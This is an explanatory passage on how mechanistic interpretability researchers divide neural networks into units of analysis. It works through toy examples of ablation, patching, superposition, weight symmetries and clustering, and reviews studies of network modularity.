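# Choosing Units of Analysis When Decomposing a Neural Network

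## The parts of a network and what it means to decompose one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts these numbers until the program does its task well. Developers choose the procedure and the general layout, but nobody chooses the individual numbers or records what they are for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out their purpose by studying the computations inside a trained network and how they lead to its outputs.

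Work in this field nearly always begins by dividing the network into parts, since even a modest language model has too many parameters for a person to follow at once. This division is called a decomposition, and the kind of part used to frame an explanation, such as a neuron, is its unit of analysis. Researchers have tried many units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in the space of a network's internal values, circuits of interacting parts and patterns across whole populations of neurons, and treats them as descriptions at different scales that can coexist. This is a fair account of practice, but it doesn't settle which unit to choose or why. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report broad agreement that the correct way to divide a network remains a central problem in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review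 written by researchers from many of the field's groups.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in a sequence of items (for text, words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position. The toy transformer below takes two bits and must output 1 at the second position if they differ and 0 if they match. Its weights are hand-picked, so every part has a known purpose, unlike the parts of a trained network.

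Each position starts with the list (bit, 0, 0), called the residual stream. Every later part of the network takes its input from this list and adds its output back to it.

The first part is an attention head, which moves information between positions. A head gives each position a share of attention and averages the information from all positions, weighted by those shares. This one gives half to each of the two positions, averages their first numbers, doubles the result to get the sum of the two bits, and adds that sum to the second slot of the list.

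The next part is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Here that function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If *s* is the number in the second slot, neuron A computes ReLU(*s*) and neuron B computes ReLU(*s* − 1). The block adds A − 2B to the third slot, which holds the answer.

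| At the second position | Input 1, 1 | Input 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the start | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| After the attention head | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Neuron A | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 0 |
| After the MLP | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |

The doubling in the head, the −1 inside neuron B and the −2 on its output are parameters, which stay the same for every input. The numbers in the table are activations, which the network recomputes for each input. One attention block and one MLP make a layer. The toy has a single layer with one head and two neurons. A real model has many layers, each with many heads and a great many neurons.

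However deep the stack, the bookkeeping stays simple. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out (leaving aside a rescaling step):

residual stream after layer *n* = starting list + (attention 1 + MLP 1) + … + (attention *n* + MLP *n*)

For the input 1, 0, the sum is (0, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1). Each attention block's contribution is itself a sum over its heads. Researchers can therefore read off what a given head or MLP added, which is a large part of why they treat heads and MLPs as parts.

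### Divide, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues split the reverse engineering of a network into three steps. The researcher decomposes the network into simpler parts, forms hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then tests those hypotheses. If a test fails, either the hypothesis or the decomposition was wrong.

We could divide the toy network into the head, neuron A and neuron B. The head counts the ones, A passes the count along, and B activates only when the count reaches two and cancels it. We could test this description by predicting, before running anything, what happens to each input when B is missing.

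A bad division can go unnoticed in the second step, describing the parts. The most common way to describe a part is to collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this produces plausible descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions among the activations. They also cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the part.

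Reverse engineering starts with components and looks for their roles, whereas what Sharkey and colleagues call concept-based interpretability starts with a role and looks for a component that fills it. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a labelled property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations. A successful linear probe gives a direction that correlates with the property. But probes can only find properties that someone thought to label, and the correlation doesn't show whether the network uses that direction.

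The limitation to labelled properties matters more because networks often don't solve problems the way people do. One small transformer learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) through a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A probe for carried digits would not have revealed this method.

The literature also describes this contrast as top-down versus bottom-up. A top-down method starts from a human theory or category and looks for the parts of the network that match it. A bottom-up method groups parts by some quantity measured in the network and interprets the groups afterwards. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) describe top-down researchers as proposing candidate algorithms for a task and trying to align them with the network. Bottom-up researchers, in their description,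 first isolate a circuit (the subset of parts and connections responsible for one behaviour) and then interpret it.

They criticise both approaches. Proposing candidate algorithms is guesswork, and a good alignment does not guarantee that the network runs the proposed algorithm. Finding a circuit is a well-posed optimisation problem, but working out what the circuit does still takes a lot of manual effort. Neither approach works for predicting the next word of ordinary text, because it is hard to write down an algorithm for this task and a search for the circuit may return the entire model.

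The terms "bottom-up" and "top-down" are used in different ways. *UniCog* (2026), a study of cognitive abilities in language models, calls an approach bottom-up if it starts with the most basic functional units, such as neurons, and top-down if it starts with observable behaviour and explains it at the level of representations. For choosing units, the useful question is whether a method's boundaries come from a human category or a measurement.

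### Removing parts and swapping them

However researchers identify a part, they usually test it by intervening on it. Ablation means removing a part, or replacing its value, to see how the output changes. For example, setting neuron B to zero on the input 1, 1 changes the toy network's answer from 0 to 2. Activation patching means copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Copying the head's output for 1, 0 into the run on 1, 1 changes the answer from 0 to 1, which is the correct answer for 1, 0.

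Patching is more selective than ablation, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating a part will do damage if the part matters for anything about that sentence, including that it is in English. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts that deal with the landmark, because the sentences are otherwise the same, while patching from an Italian version of the first sentence picks out the parts that deal with the language.

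The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Many researchers replace a part's activation with its average over a dataset because they see nothing special about zero. In the toy network, neuron B averages 1/4 over the four possible inputs. Replacing its activation with that average changes the answer for 1, 1 to 1.5, whereas replacing it with zero gave 2. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that patching results are sensitive to such methodological details, and recommends using activations from another natural prompt so that the model stays close to the inputs it normally handles.

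Results also depend on which units are tested. In the earlier run on 1, 1, patching in only neuron A from the run on 1, 0 gives −1, and patching in only neuron B gives 2. The intact network never produces either number. Patching in both neurons together gives 1, as it should. In this test, only the pair behaves like a part, which someone who tested only single neurons would miss.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general case. Restoring one of two earlier components to its correct value repairs nothing if a later component needs both, and breaking one does no harm if either is enough. Real models have this second kind of redundancy. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a language model should continue with "Mary", and researchers have found heads in GPT-2 that supply the name. When one of these heads is ablated, a previously inactive backup head does part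 of its job. One study estimated that this compensation made up for about 70% of what was lost. The ablated head therefore looks far less important than it was, though Heimersheim and Nanda note that the remaining 30% is usually still large enough to see.

### Explaining a part fully or the whole coarsely

Any explanation short enough to be useful has to leave things out. A forum post, *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, uses two terms from mathematics to distinguish ways of doing this. A subset keeps some members of a collection and drops the others, while a quotient keeps all of them but groups together those that count as equivalent. One chapter of a book is a subset because it gives the exact text of one part and no information about the rest. A summary resembles a quotient because it gives some information about the whole book but does not fix the exact wording anywhere.

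In the toy network, "neuron B comes on only when both bits are 1" explains a subset, while "the head counts, then the MLP turns the count into an answer" is a quotient. The post suggests, as an intuition, that the two kinds of explanation also differ in what they predict. If the network computes a function *f*, a full account of one part tends to give *f*(*x*) accurately for a narrow set of inputs *x*, while a coarse account of the whole tends to give only some general property of *f*(*x*), but for many inputs. A reader replied that the reverse can hold, since a small piece of a network may act as a simple filter on all sorts of inputs, while a high-level model may hold only within a limited domain. Both patterns seem possible, so the analogy with subsets and quotients is safer for the network's parts than for its inputs.

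The post's typical example of a subset is the circuit behind the John-and-Mary sentences. Its typical example of a quotient is the attempt to sort a whole network into modules, groups of parts that work together and depend more on one another than on the rest of the network. The reverse-engineered modular addition network is an example of both, because the part that researchers explained is nearly everything the network does. The two kinds of explanation converge as the subset grows or as the quotient becomes more fine-grained, with more and smaller parts.

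The post estimates that most research explains subsets, partly because that is easier to do by experiment. It argues for combining the two by first finding modules and then having different people take different modules apart in detail. This saves labour only if someone can understand one module without constantly consulting the others.

### Why neurons, heads and layers come first, and how they mislead

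The parts named in the architecture are the obvious units to try. They have labels in the code, and the contributions of heads and MLPs to the residual stream add up. There is a further reason to try neurons. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a function like the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons from all other directions in the same activation space. This gives a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, some reason to line up with a neuron. The residual stream has nothing comparable, and the toy's slots are tidy only because someone designed them that way. If you mix the stream's slots with an invertible linear map and undo the mixing in the weights that take input from it, the model behaves identically, even though every slot now holds a mixture.

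Features may not line up with neurons even when they have a reason to. In its summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the AI company Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in a vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so we learn very little about the input from knowing that one was active.

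The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. For example, two dimensions can hold three features if each feature is an arrow of length 1 and the arrows are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We store a set of features by adding up their arrows. We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored point and that feature's arrow, then applying a ReLU.

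| Features present | Stored point | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone comes back perfectly, because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two features are active, both come back at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, so that two are seldom active at once. The first of the two stored numbers changes with all three features, and the second changes with two of them. If those numbers were neurons, both would be polysemantic, and rotating the triangle would not help, since three directions cannot line up with two axes. *From Approximation to Emergence*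 (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the architecture sets the axes, training sets the feature directions, and the two need not match.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for many more features.

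These were toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, they argue, and they cite a demonstration by Lecomte and colleagues that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to go round. Much nevertheless rests on the idea, including the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. (Some recent results speak for neurons as units after all.)

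Larger architectural parts have the same problem. According to work reviewed by Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads are also polysemantic, and a single representation may be spread over several heads. Other studies in their review suggest that representations in language models span several layers, in which case a single layer is too small to contain a whole representation. Sharkey and colleagues also take experiments that edit or intervene on individual layers as a sign that a whole layer is too coarse to be a natural unit.

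## Why the weights do not sort themselves into groups

If neurons, heads and layers are unreliable units, we still can't find better ones just by ignoring the labels in the code and collecting every number in the network. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers in one sense already have the complete low-level causal story of a neural network, because its weights and activations account for everything it does. But collecting these numbers gives us no reason to count some of them as one part and the rest as another. The argument for this starts with counting, then turns to symmetry, and finally to what makes two things alike.

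### Too many groupings to inspect

There are five ways to divide three neurons into groups: all together, all apart, or any one of the three on its own with the other two paired. Mathematicians call the number of ways to divide *n* objects the Bell number, B(*n*). To compute it for *n* + 1 objects, pick one object and ask how many of the other *n* fall outside its group. If *k* of them do, there are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose which ones, and B(*k*) ways to divide those among themselves. Adding up the cases gives

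B(*n* + 1) = C(*n*, 0) B(0) + C(*n*, 1) B(1) + … + C(*n*, *n*) B(*n*), with B(0) = 1

| Neurons | Possible groupings | Time to inspect them at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 52 | 52 seconds |
| 10 | 115,975 | 32 hours |
| 20 | 51,724,158,235,372 | 1.6 million years |

These figures assume that every neuron belongs to exactly one group. If groups can overlap, ten neurons form 1,023 possible groups, and any selection of those groups is a candidate decomposition. If the parts can be directions in activation space instead of neurons, there are infinitely many candidates.

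Having many candidates doesn't make the choice arbitrary, because computers routinely search enormous spaces when they have a score for telling better candidates from worse ones. Herbert Simon gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to five hundred. A search through groupings needs a similar signal of partial progress, and someone has to choose what that signal will be.

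### Different weights, same behaviour

Very different weights can compute exactly the same function. This is a problem for the obvious way of grouping units, which is to put two units in the same group if a large weight connects them.

Suppose a linear network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The first map multiplies the inputs by 5 and 10 to give the hidden units, and the second multiplies the hidden units by 5 and 10 to give the outputs. We can insert a rotation of about 53 degrees after the first map and undo it before the second. The rotation matrix has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and its inverse has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). If we absorb the rotation into the first map and the inverse into the second, we get a new network of the same shape.

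| | First map | Second map | Both maps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | (5, 0), (0, 10) | (5, 0), (0, 10) | (25, 0), (0, 100) |
| Rotated network | (3, −8), (4, 6) | (3, 4), (−8, 6) | (25, 0), (0, 100) |

The rotation changes all eight weights but no outputs. On the input (1, 1), the hidden units hold (5, 10) in the original network and (−5, 10) in the rotated one, and both networks output (25, 100). But grouping units by their connections gives two separate channels in the original and one interconnected group in the rotated version. Rotating by other angles also preserves the outputs, so there are infinitely many such networks. Geiger and colleagues call a change of variables like this a bijective translation, meaning it keeps all the detail of the original and stays at the same granularity.

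In this example, multiplying the maps together recovers the two channels. The separation is therefore a property of the function, but it isn't visible in the individual weights. Large models have the same freedom wherever one linear map directly follows another. This includes maps along the residual stream and, inside each attention head, the matrix that extracts information from a position and the matrix that adds the result back to the stream.

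A ReLU between the two maps removes this freedom. It would change the rotated network's hidden values from (−5, 10) to (0, 10) and its output to (40, 60). This is the same property that gives neurons the special status described in the previous section. However, *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) lists two changes that still preserve the behaviour of every fully connected ReLU network.

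One reason is that we can permute the neurons in a layer without changing what the network computes, as long as each neuron keeps its own weights. A neuron's position in the layer therefore carries no information. Neuron 7 is not, by its position, more closely related to neuron 8 than to neuron 800.

The other is rescaling. For any positive number *α*, ReLU(*αz*) = *α* ReLU(*z*), so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by *α* and divide its outgoing weights by *α* without changing the function. Neuron B in the toy network of the previous section computes ReLU(*s* − 1), and the network multiplies the result by −2. It could instead compute ReLU(10*s* − 10) and multiply by −0.2. At *s* = 2, both versions contribute −2 to the answer. A researcher who discards every outgoing weight smaller than 1 in absolute value would keep neuron B in the first version and lose it in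 the second. Rescaling can also change the score that a clustering algorithm gives to a network. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) notes that rescaling also works for variants such as the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

Researchers can remove this ambiguity with a convention, such as scaling every neuron so that its incoming weight vector has length 1. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) starts its comparison of networks with a normalisation step for this reason. A convention makes the numbers comparable, but it doesn't make one scale more correct than another.

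Some networks have further symmetries. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* cites a proof by Phuong and Lampert that every architecture has some ReLU networks with no symmetries beyond these two, and shows that a substantial set of networks does have more. A simple example is a network with a neuron that never activates. If neuron B computed ReLU(*s* − 3), it would output zero for all four inputs, since *s* never exceeds 2, and its outgoing weight could take any value without changing the network's output for those inputs.

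When a ReLU network lacks such extra symmetries, its behaviour determines its weights surprisingly well. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two sets of weights that compute the same function can differ only by permutation and rescaling. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* reports that, in practice, a network's weights can often be recovered from its behaviour, up to those two changes. So symmetry alone doesn't make neurons an arbitrary way to divide a ReLU network. But these results identify neurons individually and don't show which ones belong together.

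### Likeness depends on which properties count

Grouping neurons by similarity is harder than it sounds because of a theorem Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969. He named it after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling because it implies that a duckling and a swan have as much in common as two swans do.

**Theorem.** Among *n* objects, any two belong together to exactly 2^(*n*−2) of the possible classes.

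We can prove this by counting classes. A class is any collection of the objects, so we specify one by choosing whether to include each of the *n* objects. That gives 2^*n* classes, including the empty one. If a class must contain both members of a given pair, only the other *n* − 2 choices are free, so 2^(*n*−2) classes contain the pair. This number is the same for every pair.

With four neurons P, Q, R and S there are 16 classes. P and Q share four of them: {P, Q}, {P, Q, R}, {P, Q, S} and {P, Q, R, S}. Suppose P and Q are both active on French text, while R is active on semicolons. P and R also share four classes. If we measure similarity by counting shared classes and treating them all equally, P is as similar to R as to Q.

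Some of these classes are silly. {P, R} leaves out a French neuron and includes a semicolon neuron, and nobody would put it in a paper. But ignoring it means deciding that some classes count for more than others, and the theorem doesn't establish which. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) discussed his duckling theorem alongside a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Before that date, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer the ordinary word.

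Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* reviews the main attempts to avoid this conclusion. The theorem already holds for finite collections, so the problem does not come from infinity, as some philosophers suspect. Others count only some properties as genuine, which makes the result depend on which ones they admit. If they admit every property that at least one thing has, every pair of different things again shares the same number of properties. If they admit only the most specific properties, the ones that describe a thing completely, no two different things share any, and everything is equally unlike everything else.

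Blumson proposes giving properties different weights and argues that logic limits what those weights can be. A property that combines two others with "and" should count at least as much as either of them, while one that combines them with "or" should count at most as much as either. "Active on French legal text" should therefore count at least as much as "active on French text", which should count at least as much as "active on French text or semicolons". These limits rule out some bad weightings but leave many others. Philosophers also disagree about what the weights represent. David Lewis thought they reflect how natural a property is, regardless of who is asking, while Goodman thought they reflect what matters to us.

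A researcher who wants to group neurons has to supply a weighting, usually by choosing a formula for the distance between two neurons.

### From distances to groups

Even if everyone agrees on the formula, the groups don't follow automatically, as Kleinberg (2002) showed in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*. He considered rules that use the distances between points to divide them into clusters, and asked that these rules satisfy three properties.

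- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged. It shouldn't matter whether we measure in metres or feet.
- Richness: for every possible division of the points, there are some distances for which the rule returns that division. The rule doesn't exclude any answer in advance.
- Consistency: if points in the same cluster move closer together, and points in different clusters move further apart, the clusters stay the same.

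No rule for two or more points has all three properties. Suppose one did. By richness, the rule puts every point in its own cluster for some set of distances, and puts at least two points together for another. If we multiply the second set by a large enough number, every distance in it exceeds every distance in the first. By scale invariance, the rule still puts those two points together. But we can also get these enlarged distances from the first set by only increasing distances between points in different clusters. By consistency, the rule must then keep every point separate, which is a contradiction.

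A clustering method can have any two of the properties, and ordinary methods differ in which one they lack. One simple method links any two points closer than a cut-off and treats linked points as a cluster. If the cut-off is a fixed distance, the clusters change with the unit of measurement, so scale invariance fails. If the cut-off is half the largest distance, consistency fails. Points at 0, 5 and 10 on a line stay separate, but if the last one moves to 20, the cut-off rises from 5 to 10 and the first two merge. If the method instead keeps linking the nearest points until, say, three clusters remain, it can never return four, so richness fails.

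Ackerman and Ben-David argue in *Measures of Clustering Quality* that Kleinberg's impossibility result is largely an artefact of how he set up the problem, though some people read it as proof that nobody can define clustering. They object to his consistency condition. If six tight, evenly spaced clumps of points are divided into three pairs, and the pairs are moved far apart without changing the spacing within each pair, the six clumps are as distinct as before, but a division into three now looks better. Kleinberg's condition forbids a rule that chose the six clumps from switching to the three pairs.

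Ackerman and Ben-David therefore score divisions instead of demanding a single answer. In their version, consistency means only that pulling clusters apart and tightening them never makes the existing division's score worse, though another division may come to score better. All three conditions are then compatible, which they prove by giving a score that satisfies them. The score uses one point in each cluster as its centre and divides every other point's distance to the nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest. It is the average of these ratios for the best choice of centres, and lower is better. For points at 0, 1, 10 and 11, divided into two pairs with centres at 1 and 10, both remaining points have a ratio of 1/10, so the score is 1/10. Doubling all the distances doesn't change the score.

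The reply does show that Kleinberg's theorem is no reason to give up on grouping neurons, but someone still has to choose the score. Ackerman and Ben-David offer several that satisfy their conditions, and these can rank the same groupings differently. One of them divides the largest gap we must cross when moving from point to point inside a cluster by the smallest distance between clusters. Two long parallel lines of closely spaced points do well on this score. They do badly on the score that uses centres, because a point at the end of a line is nearly as far from its own line's centre as from the other's.

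### What people choose and what they can then discover

Anyone who divides a network makes at least four decisions that the weights leave open.

- The data. Activations exist only for particular inputs, and two neurons may be active together on French text but never on English.
- The candidate parts. The items to be grouped could be neurons, directions or pieces of the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a network's parameters as a single vector with no obvious division, so their method has to add requirements that good parts should meet.
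- The measure of likeness. In the toy network, neurons A and B have the same incoming weight, yet on the input 1, 0 only A is active. They are alike by one measure and different by the other.
- The granularity. Six clumps in three pairs are six groups or three, depending on how fine a division we want.

Once the criterion is fixed, whether the network meets it is a fact about the network, so the result need not be arbitrary. Simon described a good example in 1962, near-decomposability, where the interactions between a system's subsystems are weak but not negligible.

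His illustration was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms, each with two equal cubicles. The cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees in the first room and at 10 and 0 in the second. After a few hours, both cubicles are close to 25 degrees in the first room and close to 5 in the second. After some days, the whole building is close to 15. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run and is affected only by the other room's average temperature in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the long-run changes.

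To find the rooms without a floor plan, we could measure how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles and ignore every rate below some threshold. Say there are two rooms, and the rate is 1 within a room and 0.01 between rooms. A threshold of 0.1 then gives two groups, while a threshold of 0.001 gives one. We choose the threshold, but the gap between 1 and 0.01 is a property of the building. If every rate were 0.5, no threshold would give two groups. Simon thought that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though many natural ones are, so finding the property in a particular system is informative.

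Neural networks are harder to divide into parts than buildings. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the problem that small differences can have large effects in nonlinear systems, making it hard to separate the influences of connected subsystems. Rescaling adds another problem, since an important connection can have a small weight. A researcher who finds weak connections between two groups of neurons therefore still has to intervene on one group and measure the effect on the other. Even a clear result would show only that the network divides well by that criterion, and researchers dispute whether any single division is the true one.

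## Grouping neurons by measured connections and activity

Near-decomposability suggests looking for modules by representing the network as a graph (a set of points joined by edges) and cutting it where the connections are weakest. The result depends heavily on what counts as a connection.

### From a network to a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point. Edges join neurons in adjacent layers and are weighted by the absolute value of the parameter between them, so a connection of −2 counts as much as one of +2. The graph leaves out the constants that neurons add to their inputs. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each point is a channel, meaning all the neurons that share a filter.

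To score a division of the graph they used the normalized cut, or n-cut. A neuron's degree is the total weight of its edges. For each group, we add up the weight of the edges that leave it and divide by the total degree of its members. The n-cut is the sum over groups:

n-cut = (weight leaving group 1 / total degree of group 1) + … + (weight leaving group *k* / total degree of group *k*)

A lower score is better. Dividing by total degree prevents trivial groupings, such as splitting off one weakly connected neuron, from scoring well. All of a lone neuron's edges leave its group, so it adds 1 to the score, the most any group can add.

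Suppose neurons a1 and a2 feed b1 and b2. The weights from a1 to b1 and from a2 to b2 are 1, and the other two weights are 0.1. Every neuron has degree 1.1. If we group a1 with b1 and a2 with b2, the edges leaving each pair weigh 0.2 and the pair's total degree is 2.2. Each pair contributes 0.2/2.2 = 0.09, and the n-cut is 0.18. Grouping a1 with a2 and b1 with b2 gives 2, the worst possible score for two groups, because every edge crosses the boundary.

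Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives a probability. If we pick a group at random and then pick one of the edges attached to its members, with heavier edges more likely to be picked, this is the chance that the edge leaves the group. For the pairs, it is 9%.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as graphs grow. Spectral clustering solves an easier version, in which a neuron's membership in a group can be any number instead of just in or out. It has three steps.

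1. Put the edge weights in a matrix *A* and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix *D*, and compute *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*).
2. Find the *k* eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor.) Each eigenvector gives every neuron one number, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers.
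3. Treat each neuron's *k* numbers as coordinates, and group nearby points with *k*-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of *k* movable centres.

For the four neurons and *k* = 2, the first eigenvector has a 1 for every neuron. The second has a 1 for a1 and b1 and a −1 for a2 and b2. This places a1 and b1 at (1, 1) and a2 and b2 at (1, −1), so *k*-means returns those two pairs.

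### The score changes when the function does not

Rescaling a ReLU neuron, as in the previous section, leaves the network's function unchanged but can change its n-cut. Here is what happens if we multiply a1's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10:

| | Original | a1 rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Edge a1–b1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Edge a1–b2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Edge a2–b1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Edge a2–b2 | 1 | 1 |
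| First pair | 0.2/2.2 = 0.09 | 0.11/0.31 = 0.35 |
| Second pair | 0.2/2.2 = 0.09 | 0.11/2.11 = 0.05 |
| n-cut | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The pairs are still the best division into two, but their n-cut has more than doubled. This small graph leaves out a1's incoming weights. If we give each a-neuron one input with weight 1 and add that input to its group, the same rescaling instead lowers the n-cut from 0.10 to 0.03, because the edge that grew is now inside a group.

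Filan and colleagues guarded against this only when they trained networks with an extra reward for being easy to cluster, because training could have increased that reward just by rescaling neurons. After each training step, they rescaled every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias together formed a vector of length √2. The scores they reported for ordinary networks use whatever scales training produced.

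### Trained networks against shuffled ones

A clustering algorithm can find groups even among random weights, because the weights differ in size. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. They divided the neurons in each network and each copy into 12 groups, then checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut than every copy.

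They did this for standalone multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and for small convolutional networks. They trained both kinds to classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and trained a larger convolutional network, VGG, to classify small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They tested each network before and after pruning, which removed 90% of its weights during further training. They also varied the regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. The methods were dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and L1 and L2 penalties, which discourage large weights by penalising their absolute values and their squares respectively.

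The table gives the number of networks that beat all 50 of their shuffled copies, before and after pruning.

| Regularisation | MLPs | Small convolutional networks | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, then 10 of 10 | 1, then 0 of 10 | 0, then 0 of 5 |
| Dropout | 10, then 10 of 10 | 2, then 0 of 10 | 0, then 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 0, then 0 of 10 | 0, then 0 of 10 | 0, then 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 1, then 6 of 10 | 10, then 0 of 10 | 0, then 0 of 5 |
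| Dropout and L2 | not tested | not tested | 1, then 4 of 5 |

Pruning has no consistent effect on how a network's n-cut compares with those of its shuffled copies. It improved the comparison for VGG networks trained with dropout, but eliminated the advantage over shuffled copies for small convolutional networks trained with an L2 penalty. Pruning lowers the n-cut of the MLPs, but it also lowers the n-cut of their shuffled copies, because a network with fewer connections is easier to cut. Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

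The differences are reliable in some of these settings, but they are small. Pruned MLPs trained on digits without regularisation had an average n-cut of 8.88, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies. With 12 groups, an edge picked as above therefore leaves its group 74% of the time in the trained network and 77% in a shuffled one. With dropout, the figure for trained networks is 70%. Most of the connection weight still runs between the groups. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It also reported that five of ten MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout were less clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled copies.

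The number of groups, *k*, also affects the result. Filan and colleagues repeated the test on 40 pruned MLPs with other values of *k*, this time against 320 shuffled copies. No network beat every copy with 2 groups, but 37 did with 4 groups, all 40 did with 7, and 39 did with 10.

Any structure seems to come from learning and not from the training procedure alone. The researchers first trained MLPs on random noise with random labels. The networks failed to learn the labels, and none beat all its shuffled copies. When the researchers cut the dataset to 3,000 images and trained for longer, all ten networks without dropout memorised the labels and beat their copies.

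Another experiment used images of two digits side by side. In one version, the network had to add the digits and give the last digit of the sum, so it could usefully process the two halves separately. In the other, both halves showed the same digit, and the network only had to name it. Before pruning, all five networks trained on sums beat their shuffled copies, compared with two of the five trained on matching digits. We would expect this if separate computations produce separable groups.

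### Whether the groups have distinct functions

Strongly connected neurons do not necessarily perform a recognisable function as a group. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on groups found by the same kind of spectral clustering. They clustered each network by its weights and, separately, by how strongly the neurons' activations correlated. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

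The first measure was importance, the drop in accuracy after ablating the group. Clustering produced unusually important groups more often than chance would. The average group was more important than a random set of neurons in VGG-16, a large image classifier, but slightly less important in ResNet-18, another classifier. So clustering seems to find some groups worth studying, along with others that are no better than random sets.

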